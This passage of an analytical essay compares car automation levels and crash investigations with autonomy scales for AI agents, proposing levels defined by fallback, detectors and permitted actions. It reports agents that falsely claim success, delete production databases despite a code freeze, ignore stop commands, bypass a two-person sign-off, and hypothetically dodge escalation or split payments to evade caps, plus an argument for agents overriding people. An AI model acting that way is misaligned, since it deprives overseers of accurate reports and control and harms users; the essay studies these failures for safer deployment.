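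A camera pointed at the driver's face is a better check than a sensor in the steering wheel, but it hasn't solved the problem either. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, uses such a camera. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on hit stationary vehicles, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and people died in both crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, examined both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The board found that Ford's monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement", as quoted in Collision Repair Mag.

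San Antonio is the more telling case because the Philadelphia driver would have been dangerous in any car. The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to a driver who was probably looking at the navigation screen and relied too much on the automation. It reports that the Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, though it also criticised Ford for letting the system run at such a speed. The board recommended, among other things, better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards for partial automation.

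### The design made the driver a worse supervisor

Some of Autopilot's features discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, a problem that better monitoring would not have fixed. In the other Level 2 cars that NHTSA tested, a driver could nudge the wheel, for instance to give a cyclist more room, and lane-keeping would pause and then resume. Autopilot resisted the nudge, and if the driver pushed harder, Autosteer switched off until the driver turned it back on. Drivers who wanted to keep it on had a reason to avoid adjusting the steering.

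The accidental overrides were a direct result. NHTSA studied 55 of them in depth, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering had switched Autosteer off. Cruise control was still holding the speed, so the car felt much as it had before. Under J3016, the driver was clearly the one steering at that moment, but apparently didn't know it.

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", arguing that it suggests to drivers that they aren't in control, whereas other makers use words such as "assist" or "team". This is plausible, but NHTSA did not measure how much the name changed drivers' behaviour. The steering behaviour is stronger evidence because it appears in crash logs.

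In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws with FSD on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most, the car ran a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first stopped and then set off again. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

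NHTSA is asking whether such manoeuvres, when unexpected, "forestall the driver's supervision". An Autopilot driver who watched the road could usually have seen the stopped lorry or the school bus. But even an attentive FSD driver waiting at a red light sees nothing wrong until the car moves. To catch the error in time, they would have to predict what the software was about to do, and some of the people who complained said it gave no warning. Paying attention doesn't help if the driver has less time than a person needs to react. Most of the 58 reports are complaints from drivers, though, and NHTSA has not yet established how much time they had. Tesla twice got more time to hand over its crash data, the second time until 9 March 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

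Another FSD investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, and added software meant to detect when the cameras could no longer see well. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to a full engineering analysis in March 2026. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that a recall could cover 3.2 million cars.

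Under J3016, the driver of a Level 2 car decides whether conditions suit the system. A driver can see fog, but can't directly see how badly it affects the cameras. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency treats a missing alert as a possible defect, although J3016's definition of Level 2 doesn't promise the driver an alert. NHTSA is right to ask for more than the definition does, because when a duty depends on information that only the system has, the maker has to design the system to pass it on.

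### The maker could leave the burden with the driver

A company that classifies its system as Level 2 assigns the hardest part of the work to its customer. It can then make the system more capable and more attractive to buyers without taking on any of the driver's duties. FSD does far more of the driving than Autopilot, but the driver has the same formal role in both. Even in the document that opened the FSD investigation, NHTSA wrote that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times" for driving the vehicle.

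The record only partly supports this criticism, because a Level 2 label evidently doesn't protect a maker from all blame. NHTSA described the drivers' inattention as "foreseeable misuse" and treated Autopilot's weak controls as a safety defect, which led to the recall. A Florida jury also assigned Tesla part of the blame for one fatal Autopilot crash.

Drivers bore the burden of supervising Autopilot for a long time. The crashes in NHTSA's review go back to early 2018, and the recall came at the end of 2023. Much of the remedy also placed new demands on drivers, who had to respond to bigger warnings, risk a suspension and find the right menu. Tesla could have reduced the supervision needed by restricting Autopilot to the highways for which it was mainly designed, but it chose stricter attention checks on other roads instead.

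Tesla also holds most of the data that could settle whether a driver or the system was at fault. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US deaths in cars that had stopped in live motorway lanes with driver assistance on. In its reports to NHTSA, Tesla blacked out the account of each crash, the software version and the operating area field as confidential business information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes further reports with parts missing. A company may have legitimate reasons to keep its software version secret, but it is harder to see why the account of a fatal crash should be confidential.

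### Whether J3016 is to blame

J3016's defenders can fairly reply that the standard only describes systems, so a manufacturer that follows it must still satisfy safety law. On this view, Tesla's design and slow regulation are to blame for the crashes, and a different vocabulary would not have prevented them.

That is true of J3016 as written, but regulators and companies use it for more than vocabulary. In *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the NTSB cites J3016 for the statement that Level 2 requires the driver to be "fully responsible for driving the vehicle". J3016's warning about legal meanings did not keep federal crash investigators from turning a list of driving tasks into a statement about responsibility. Anyone who writes a scale for AI agents should expect readers to do the same.

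Tesla's design was also unusual. NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did a lot. If other makers' drivers supervise well enough, giving drivers the job can work, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. NHTSA did not base its comparison on crash rates, and most of the other makers it asked learn about crashes mainly when customers file claims, so their counts would be low whatever their drivers did. Ford's system has had crashes too. Tesla was also not the outlier in a survey of regular users that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2022, although the survey measured how comfortable drivers felt and not whether they looked away. It found that 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise, which has a camera on the driver, were comfortable treating their car as self-driving,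 compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

The wide variation between makers is itself a problem for the scale. A car that checks the driver's eyes and a car that checks for a hand on the wheel are both Level 2. A buyer can learn from the level what the driver is supposed to do, but not whether the car helps the driver do it.

Some crashes have little to do with supervision. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, Condon reports. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of the car's data, published in July, the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the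 driver pressed the pedal. Still, this crash shouldn't count as a case of a driver failing to catch the system's error. It also differs from the 111 accidental overrides in NHTSA's review, where the car's design made it hard for drivers to realise they had taken over.

### A stricter rule in Europe

European regulators don't leave verification to the maker. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance, requires a system to monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if they aren't. The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD under this regulation in April 2026, and Tesla has been seeking approval across the European Union since then.

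The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected at once, warning in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's approval. But Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October, while Tesla offered to change the system's name.

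In September, Popa expected the member states to vote in October, but they didn't. The committee scheduled only 25 minutes of further discussion for its 6 October meeting, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. The next meeting then moved to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), dated 1 December, describes a vote at that meeting as possible. The European Commission wants safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval, Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

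Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, which describes the driver's role much better than "Full Self-Driving" did. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the system keeps the driver attentive, because the Dutch regulator approved it but sealed the safety review at Tesla's request.

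## Choosing what an agent's level should measure

J3016 still counts a driver who has stopped watching the road as the person watching it. Anyone defining levels for AI agents can try to repair that scheme or measure something else. Most authors so far have done the latter, but they disagree about what to measure. As a result, the same agent can have no grade on one published scale and be one step from the top on another.

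### What the existing scales measure

Scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines by remote control. Morris and colleagues applied the idea to modern AI in 2023 with "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). As *Defining AI Agents* explains, they graded performance, from an unskilled person's standard to better than any human. They also graded autonomy by the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and finally "agent", meaning a fully autonomous AI. They expected the higher roles to become possible as performance improved.

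Three years later, vendors use "agent" for software that drafts invoices for a clerk to approve, an example of how quickly vocabulary that depends on the state of the technology goes out of date.

To compare the newer scales, suppose the wholesaler puts a clerk on call overnight. The invoice agent still pays about 150 invoices a night without approval. When an invoice falls outside the agent's ODD, like the one for €48,000 with the new account number, it holds the payment and phones the clerk.

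*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels into six steps that depend mostly on how many tasks a system can do by itself. A system has "restricted" autonomy if it automates a single task, "partial" autonomy if it automates a range of tasks, "intermediate" autonomy if it automates most tasks, and "high" autonomy if it automates all tasks in certain circumstances. An agent's level therefore depends on how its tasks are counted. The invoice agent has restricted autonomy if paying invoices is one task, but if reading, matching and paying are separate tasks, it does all of them in certain circumstances and has high autonomy, one step below "full".

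The adaptation also changes who the fallback is. A Level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop, but at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's equivalent level, the principal (whoever the agent works for) keeps oversight for when the right circumstances no longer hold. This is closer to SAE's Level 3, so a reader who knows the car levels could easily misjudge who has to be ready.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each level after the user's role:

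1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives feedback and direction, but may have no way to take over.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker it can't resolve, such as a missing password, or needs sign-off for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

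Both the TrustX framework and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adopt these levels. The invoice agent is at Level 4 because it contacts the clerk only about invoices it can't resolve.

The user's role is much more informative than a count of tasks, and it comes close to identifying the fallback. But Level 5 doesn't distinguish between agents that respond very differently to a problem when nobody is on call. One agent might hold the €48,000 payment, record why and leave a note for the morning. Another might change the account number in the supplier file so that the invoice matches, and then pay. Both are at Level 5 because neither involves a user. The second fits the description better, since Feng and colleagues expect a Level 5 agent to keep trying solutions until it resolves a blocker, or to find a way around it.

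ExxonMobil's Allowed Autonomy Level measures how much autonomy an agent is permitted. Zheng and colleagues nickname its five steps "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off", after what people still have to do. At "eyes on", the agent acts under supervision, and every action needs a person's approval, a way back to the previous step or some other means of limiting the damage. At "mind on", people set goals and limits in advance and stay available for exceptions, and the agent may take irreversible actions. The invoice agent is therefore running at "mind on". ExxonMobil's reviewers would probably rate its capability as that of a "junior operator", which completes tasks that people define for it, and the framework allows such agents to go no higher than "eyes on". Because the scale sets out what a company should permit, people can use it to judge an arrangement as well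 as describe it.

In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) grades systems by how much of themselves they may change. A self-tuning system adjusts its own settings, a self-rewriting one replaces its own code, and a self-architecting one, which Tan considers aspirational, would change its whole design. The invoice agent makes decisions all night, but it would have no grade even if it moved millions of euros, because it can't revise how it makes them. Software that adds servers when it forecasts a busy hour would count as self-tuning. This makes sense for computing infrastructure, which Tan wrote the scale for, but it wouldn't help the finance team.

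*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) presents a draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, for discussion. Its levels follow SAE's numbering and differ mainly in when a person has input into what the agent does. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a whole plan. At Level 3 the agent decides within set boundaries and escalates whatever exceeds them. At Level 4 people no longer approve anything, but they watch for anomalies, potentially around the clock, and have a kill switch. At Level 5 the agent sets its own goals, which Reavis thinks no company should allow today.

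The invoice agent is at Level 3 here, and also on the scale in Mirsky (2025), *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, where a Level 3 agent decides when to hand control back to a person. But somebody may have to watch an agent at Reavis's Level 4 all night, whereas nobody has to watch a car at SAE's Level 4. A finance director who bought a "Level 4" agent therefore wouldn't know whether it called for fewer night staff or more.

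The table adds one change. To save money, the wholesaler cancels the on-call rota and leaves everything else as it was.

| Scale | What separates the levels | Invoice agent with a clerk on call | Same agent with nobody on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | The AI's role | Level 4, "expert" | Level 5, "agent" |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Range of tasks | Restricted or high autonomy, depending on how one counts tasks | No change |
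| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4, approver | Level 4 by design, though nobody answers |
| Zheng and colleagues | Permission | "Mind on" | "Mind on" on paper, though that assumes people are available |
| Tan | Authority to revise the system | No grade | No grade |
| Reavis | When a person gets a say | Level 3 | Level 3, escalating to nobody |
| Fallback | Who must act when the agent can't continue | The clerk | Nobody, which is a fault to correct |

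At 3 a.m., whether a clerk is on duty to take over from the agent matters most, but on most of the scales the agent's level is the same either way. On the "Levels of AGI" scale, the agent even moves up a level when the company stops paying for the clerks' rota.

### The case for fallback

Defining levels by fallback exposes agents that have no fallback, and it also keeps an agent's level from changing each time models improve. If the vendor installs a better model and the agent misreads half as many digits, the clerk still has to answer the phone at night, so the level stays the same. Zheng and colleagues make this stability a design principle because levels that depend on particular capabilities or benchmarks soon become obsolete. One of ExxonMobil's own agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could technically run with "mind on", but the company keeps it at "eyes on" because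 an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. That reason would still apply if the agent had a better model.

Feng and colleagues also want to separate autonomy from capability, but the test they propose depends on capability. In their "assisted evaluation", testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen pass rate, they class it as Level 5. Otherwise, they gradually add help until it passes, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. A better model needs less help, so it gets a higher level even if the company using it requires a person to approve every step.

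The evidence that an agent meets a fallback level can go out of date even when the level's definition stays the same. Hsu and colleagues would let a model update void or narrow the assurance a company has given about its agent. This seems right, because the weekend's new model may misread fewer digits but fail to phone the clerk in cases where the old one would have. The company therefore has to repeat its tests after an update, even though the agent's level has not changed.

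A company can also use a fallback level to work out whom to have ready. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which applies the SAE levels to company software, requires at Level 3 that the organisation have enough capacity to handle the flow of escalations. With the other scales, a company has to infer its staffing needs.

Some evidence suggests that these arrangements matter as much as the model does. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. They concluded that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was deployed as well as on the underlying model. The same model can fail differently on the same task in two deployments. All 12 kinds occurred both where users took part at every step and where agents worked alone, so a low level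 doesn't guarantee safety. The collection can't show how often each kind occurs, because it contains only publicly reported failures.

Outsiders can also test a claim about fallback. Reavis leaves open what an audit of an autonomy level would look like, but for the invoice agent, an auditor could start by submitting an invoice with a changed account number at 3 a.m. and seeing who answers the call. One unanswered call would show that something is wrong with the company's claim, though even a hundred answered calls wouldn't prove that the clerk will answer the next one.

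### When the agent fails silently

Defining autonomy levels by fallback assumes that someone will alert the fallback when the agent fails. Agents often fail without any sign of trouble, and then even the best-prepared fallback won't know to step in.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success when the system they were working in shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of test tasks in personal apps, these false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal when they have finished. False reports were more common on easier tasks because agents declared success after very little checking. Having a second language model judge the work didn't solve the problem, because the judges treated the agents' confident closing messages as evidence of success.

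Ordinary software testing doesn't catch everything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs behind 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, and still fails silently. In the most dangerous cases, the language model turned an error into a fluent, plausible report for the user. This is one researcher's study of one system, but the same failure could happen in a finance department. If the bank's software returned an empty page, the agent might write that all payments had cleared.

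A warning often fails to stop an agent from reporting suspect data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers tools that return wrong data without an error message. When a consistency check failed and agents received a plain warning, their stated confidence fell and many mentioned the warning, but they still reported the suspect figure in 64.4% of runs. The proposed remedy is to move the decision from the agent to the harness, the code that carries out the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds a result if an exact check fails twice, but only attaches a warning if the check is a learned one, which may itself be wrong.

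This objection is valid against any level that specifies only the fallback. The level must also specify a detector, the person or system responsible for determining that something has gone wrong and triggering the fallback.

Naming the detector also makes clear what the person's job is. If a rule compares every account number with the supplier file and rings the clerk when they differ, the clerk can sleep until the phone rings. But if the clerk is the only detector, the clerk is a supervisor who must watch payments all night, and will probably watch them about as well as the Level 2 drivers watched the road. A scale based only on who the fallback is would put both clerks on the same level.

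An agent is usually a poor detector of its own failures. Tan requires every self-rewriting system to have a detector for when its methods have stopped working, and considers self-assessment harder than the skill it assesses. An agent that misreads a 1 as a 7 tends to misread it again when it checks its work. A separate rule can be simple, as long as it fails for different reasons than the agent does.

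Separate detectors also make mistakes. In the tests of silent tool failures, an AI judge with access to the consistency check flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but also 13.9% of the sound ones. At that rate, the clerk would get about 21 false alarms in a night of 150 payments and would soon stop taking the calls seriously. An exact comparison of account numbers makes no such errors, but it can't detect a misread amount. A company therefore has to state which failures each detector covers and which ones none of them covers.

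### Actions that nobody can undo

Even a prompt alarm may come too late, and it makes little difference who the fallback is if nothing is left to save. Wang and colleagues include the case of a coding agent in Cursor, a programming tool, that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

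But a fallback can still stop an action before it happens, even if they couldn't reverse it afterwards. The clerk who answers within fifteen minutes can stop a payment that the agent has held, but not a deletion that takes nine seconds. So nobody can tell whether a named person can act as the fallback without knowing what the agent may do before it calls them.

To write this down, Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, ranging from reading data to creating further agents. They class drafts as fully reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible. A company would list the classes it permits and those it prohibits. Based on actions alone, they rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, even though only the assistant has a person involved at every step.

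Companies can also delay an action so that a fallback has time to act. The wholesaler could have its bank hold any payment to a changed account until 9 a.m. That would give the finance team an hour to cancel the payment, and if they didn't, it would still meet the supplier's noon deadline. This doesn't work everywhere, since a shop can't make a customer wait until morning for someone to review a card payment.

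### Chains of agents and vendors

The wholesaler might use one agent to read invoices, another to match them and a third to instruct the bank, each from a different vendor. Hsu and colleagues point out that such a chain can take an action that none of its agents could take alone. Errors also pass along the chain. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, and traces how a security omission at one stage passes through later stages. In Feng and colleagues' framework, the "user" who approves an agent's action may be another agent, with no more information about who owns the bank account.

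The solution is to ask who the fallback is for each action that affects anyone outside the chain, rather than for each agent in it. However many agents handle the €48,000 invoice, the instruction goes to the bank only once, and the wholesaler can name someone who is able to stop it at that point. Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about capability. Each part of ExxonMobil's data-repair system rates as a junior operator, but together the parts plan and pursue a goal as a senior operator would, so reviewers have to assess the whole system.

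This works within one company but less well between companies. Suppose the supplier's billing agent sends out new bank details and the wholesaler's agent accepts them. Each firm may have an excellent fallback for its own agent, but nobody may be responsible for checking what passed between the two. The firms could settle that by contract. It's harder to see what anyone could settle in advance with people who don't know they depend on an agent. Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's elevated access to get past a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues note that the people who lost the service had never dealt with Kiro.

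One person may also be the fallback for many agents. At the US bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on a single platform, according to Hsu and colleagues. A faulty component on a shared platform would appear in every agent that uses it at once, so their requests for help would probably arrive together. A rota staffed for an average night would not be able to handle them all.

### Small and large harms at the same level

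The invoice agent has the same fallback whether it is paying €48 for stationery or €48,000 for stock. The stakes in Wang and colleagues' incidents vary at least as much. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Reavis makes the same complaint about autonomy levels generally, arguing that Level 3 autonomy over easily reversible actions is a very different risk from Level 3 autonomy over financial transactions.

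If an agent's level also depends on how much harm it could do, people can't tell from the level whether to keep staff on call. The AAM/5C model does something like this, since its Level 3 systems carry out acts of low or moderate criticality and its Level 4 systems also carry out highly critical ones. A system that only does trivial things then can't reach Level 4, even if it never needs a person.

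Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use a separate scale called efficacy. It combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or affected by the agent only through people. Keeping the scales separate is sensible, but efficacy has no obvious place for a bank transfer, which is real, involves no human intermediary and moves no physical object. They describe the scale as initial guidance. For the wholesaler, a limit in euros would be more useful.

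The objection is correct, but it shows only that a fallback level is not a risk rating. Limits on harm belong in the ODD and in the list of permitted actions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes this approach to research systems, recommending that developers report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk. Readers will probably treat the level as a risk rating anyway, and the best protection against this is to print the limits beside it every time.

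### Agents with the wrong goal

A level at which the agent is supposed to call for help only works if the agent does call. Suppose the invoice agent's target is to leave as few invoices unpaid as possible by morning. Phoning the clerk about the €48,000 invoice instead of paying it would leave one more unpaid, so the better the agent is at pursuing its target, the less often it will call the clerk.

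Wang and colleagues describe cases in which agents carried on against explicit instructions. A coding agent from Replit deleted a company's production database during a freeze on all changes. Another agent, built on OpenClaw, began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Neither case shows that the agent had a wrong goal, since a misunderstanding could look the same from outside. But in both, the user's only protection was the agent's willingness to obey. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions, in which case the fallback would fail even though the user had answered every request.

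Mirsky argues that agents should sometimes override people deliberately, as a guide dog does when it refuses to lead its owner into traffic. The dog is a good example because standing still is close to a safe state. Mirsky also describes a warehouse robot that breaks out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. That might be the right thing to do, but an agent that may set aside its limits whenever it judges best can also set aside its fallback, so nobody could know in advance who would make the final decision.

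As with silent failures, much of the solution is outside the agent. Reavis insists that software must enforce an agent's boundaries, since a written policy can't stop an agent that has the access to violate it. If the bank refuses any new account number without a code that only the clerk has, the payment won't go through, whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

That is only a partial answer, because rules stop only what their writers anticipated. If the bank blocks payments above €5,000, an agent could still send €48,000 in twelve payments of €4,000. Anyone who assigns a fallback level assumes that the agent isn't working against the arrangement, and the level can't establish that.

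### What a level has to state

Given these objections, the wholesaler would have to declare more than a level number. It would state that the fallback is a clerk on call, who answers within fifteen minutes. The detectors are the rule that compares account numbers and the alarm that sounds when the agent has sent no signal for ten minutes. The operational design domain (ODD) covers invoices in euros, up to a stated amount, from suppliers on file, with a matching purchase order and unchanged bank details, on nights when somebody is on call. The agent may pay or hold an invoice, and software prevents it from editing the supplier file.

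Writing it out like this shows that neither detector would catch a misread amount, which the finance team could not have learned from the label "Level 3". A separate rule that compares each payment with its purchase order would close this gap.

Hsu and colleagues' profiles have similar parts: a tier that names the fallback, an ODD, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around the agent. Detection would fall under the controls, in a catalogue of fifty-five. It should be listed next to the fallback instead, because a company can have dozens of controls and still have none that would detect the failure it is facing.

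### Why developers' thresholds still need capability measures

AI developers also publish risk thresholds, at which they commit to stronger safeguards for a model. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which set some thresholds by whether a model can complete certain long tasks by itself, such as AI research or earning its own revenue. It would be a mistake to replace these thresholds with levels based on fallback.

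Who the fallback is depends on the deployment, and a developer has to assess a model before it knows how the model will be deployed. Some customers will have a clerk on call and others will have nobody, and someone who steals the model can remove every human check. The developer needs to know what the model could do in the worst of these cases, which only a measure of capability can show.

Feng and colleagues fairly criticize how developers measure capability. Suppose one agent earns money by itself, and another fails alone but succeeds if a user clicks "approve". Under a threshold that counts only unaided success, the second agent would count as safer, though the risks are much the same. This is a good reason to test models with different amounts of human help. Such tests would still measure capability, but they would measure it better.

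Capability also limits what a fallback level can guarantee. The rule on account numbers protects the wholesaler only while the agent can't get around it, which depends on both the agent's permissions and its skill at defeating software controls. The wholesaler needs evidence about that skill and could hardly produce it without the developer's help.

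## Assigning a level to an agent by its fallback

The most direct proposal for including the fallback in an agent's level comes from banking. In September 2026, Michael Hsu and colleagues circulated a working draft of the Agent Reliability Profile, a standard record of what one installed agent may do, in what conditions, and who or what takes over when it can't continue. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks.

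In April 2026 the OCC and two other US regulators revised their guidance on model risk, but left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changes quickly. Banks therefore have no agreed way to tell an examiner, or each other, what an agent may do. Hsu and colleagues want the Profile to provide a shared vocabulary. They wrote it for finance, but think it could work in other fields if experts in those fields rewrote the details, especially those about operating conditions.

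### Tiers T0 to T4, and U

| Tier | What the agent does | Who is the fallback | Example from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable, because the person is doing the task | Drafting a summary of an earnings call for an analyst to publish |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, when a person asks | The person, continuously | Drafting an email that a bank manager edits and sends |
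| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person, continuously | Filling in a loan application, with a pause before each change to the bank's systems |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, at the system's request | Closing low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalating unfamiliar patterns |
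| T4 | Acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces | The system, which goes into a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Approving or declining card payments within milliseconds |
| U | Unprofiled: nobody has specified the fallback, the limits or the permitted actions | Undefined | None |

T3 and T4 are close to SAE Levels 3 and 4. Nothing corresponds to Level 5, since every Profile has to state an operational design domain (ODD).

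T2 resembles SAE Level 2, but a Level 2 car keeps moving when its driver looks away, while a T2 agent waits until somebody approves the next step. The danger at T2 is a clerk who approves everything, since an absent clerk only delays the agent.

A higher tier is not necessarily riskier. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. For example, the wholesaler would be better off with an invoice agent that always holds doubtful payments than with one that relies on a clerk who doesn't answer the phone.

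### Why a product has no tier

Hsu and colleagues assign the tier to a deployment, so a vendor can't settle its product's tier in advance. In their example, an agent that can only read data in a test environment poses a different risk from the same agent with credentials for the live systems.

The vendor's test results can still be evidence, for example that the invoice agent reads smudged digits well, but they can't show whether the wholesaler has anyone on call.

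A company can also be wrong about its own deployment. Its policy may give an agent read-only access while the agent's credentials allow it to write. The Profile records the conflict, and testers then find out what the agent can do. Hsu and colleagues likewise want to base the tier on evidence, starting with the configuration and using the agent's record in use to confirm it.

### What the tier leaves out

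Two T3 agents may need people with different skills, and their mistakes may have very different costs. The Profile therefore states the scope of a deployment D as five items:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the tier, O is the ODD, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions the agent may and may not take, and C is the control envelope, meaning everything that contains the agent. Hsu and colleagues count the two lists of actions as one axis, which makes four axes in total.

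For the operational design domain (ODD), the paper lists 52 possible uses in finance, from complaint handling to margin calls. It also calls for the agent to detect when it has left its ODD, and then halt, refuse or escalate. For instance, a market research agent should refuse to act on a margin call.

The actions fall into twelve classes:

| Class | Example | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo |
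| A2: Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3: Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully |
| A4: Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Fully |
| A5: Write to internal records | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6: Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7: Contact outsiders | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8: Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly |
| A9: Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
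| A10: File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11: Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds to the risk |
| A12: Delegate | Create another agent | The agent gains more reach |

The control envelope has up to six layers. For the wholesaler, the model might flag any payment for which its confidence is low, the payment tool might reject amounts above a cap, the software around the model might log every call, and the environment might block the agent's access to other company systems. The other two layers govern messages between agents and the platform on which a company builds them. Hsu and colleagues only want to establish whether the envelope a company claims to have exists, and they don't prescribe one.

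Each part of the scope is a claim that testers can disprove. The tier is wrong if the logs show that people approve the agent's actions without reviewing them. The operational design domain is wrong if the agent keeps operating outside it. The list of actions is wrong if the agent's credentials allow actions that aren't on it, and the control envelope is wrong if a documented control is missing from the running system. A Profile also has "floors", which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average results are. For example, an agent that investigates financial crime fails if it invents a single fact in a report.

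Hsu and colleagues grade the evidence separately from the tier. An Asserted Profile is based on the company's documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. For a Validated Profile, the company tests the agent in its own environment, and for a Verified Profile, a qualified outsider runs the same tests. The grade can differ between the four axes, and the overall grade is the lowest of the four. Using the lowest grade is sensible because thorough tests of spending caps don't show whether the clerk answers the phone.

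### Six steps

The draft has categories and tests but no short procedure for a company that has to choose a tier. Its categories fit into six steps, with one addition, a named detector for each failure:

1. List every action the agent can take, going by its credentials and not by its job description.
2. State the ODD, including which people must be available.
3. For each way an action can fail, name the detector and the fallback.
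4. Check that each fallback has the time, the access and the skill to act.
5. Assign a declared level to each action.
6. Compare the declared level with the records and correct it.

The order matters because a company that chooses a level first will tend to look for a fallback that fits it. The fourth step is most likely to change the result.

### The invoice agent, action by action

Suppose the wholesaler's agent, which still has a clerk on call overnight, also drafts queries to suppliers for a clerk to send in the morning. Suppose the wholesaler also relaxes its ban on editing the supplier file. The agent may now enter a supplier's new bank details during office hours, but a clerk must approve them before they are added to the file.

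| Action | Class | What can fail | Detector | Fallback | Declared level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
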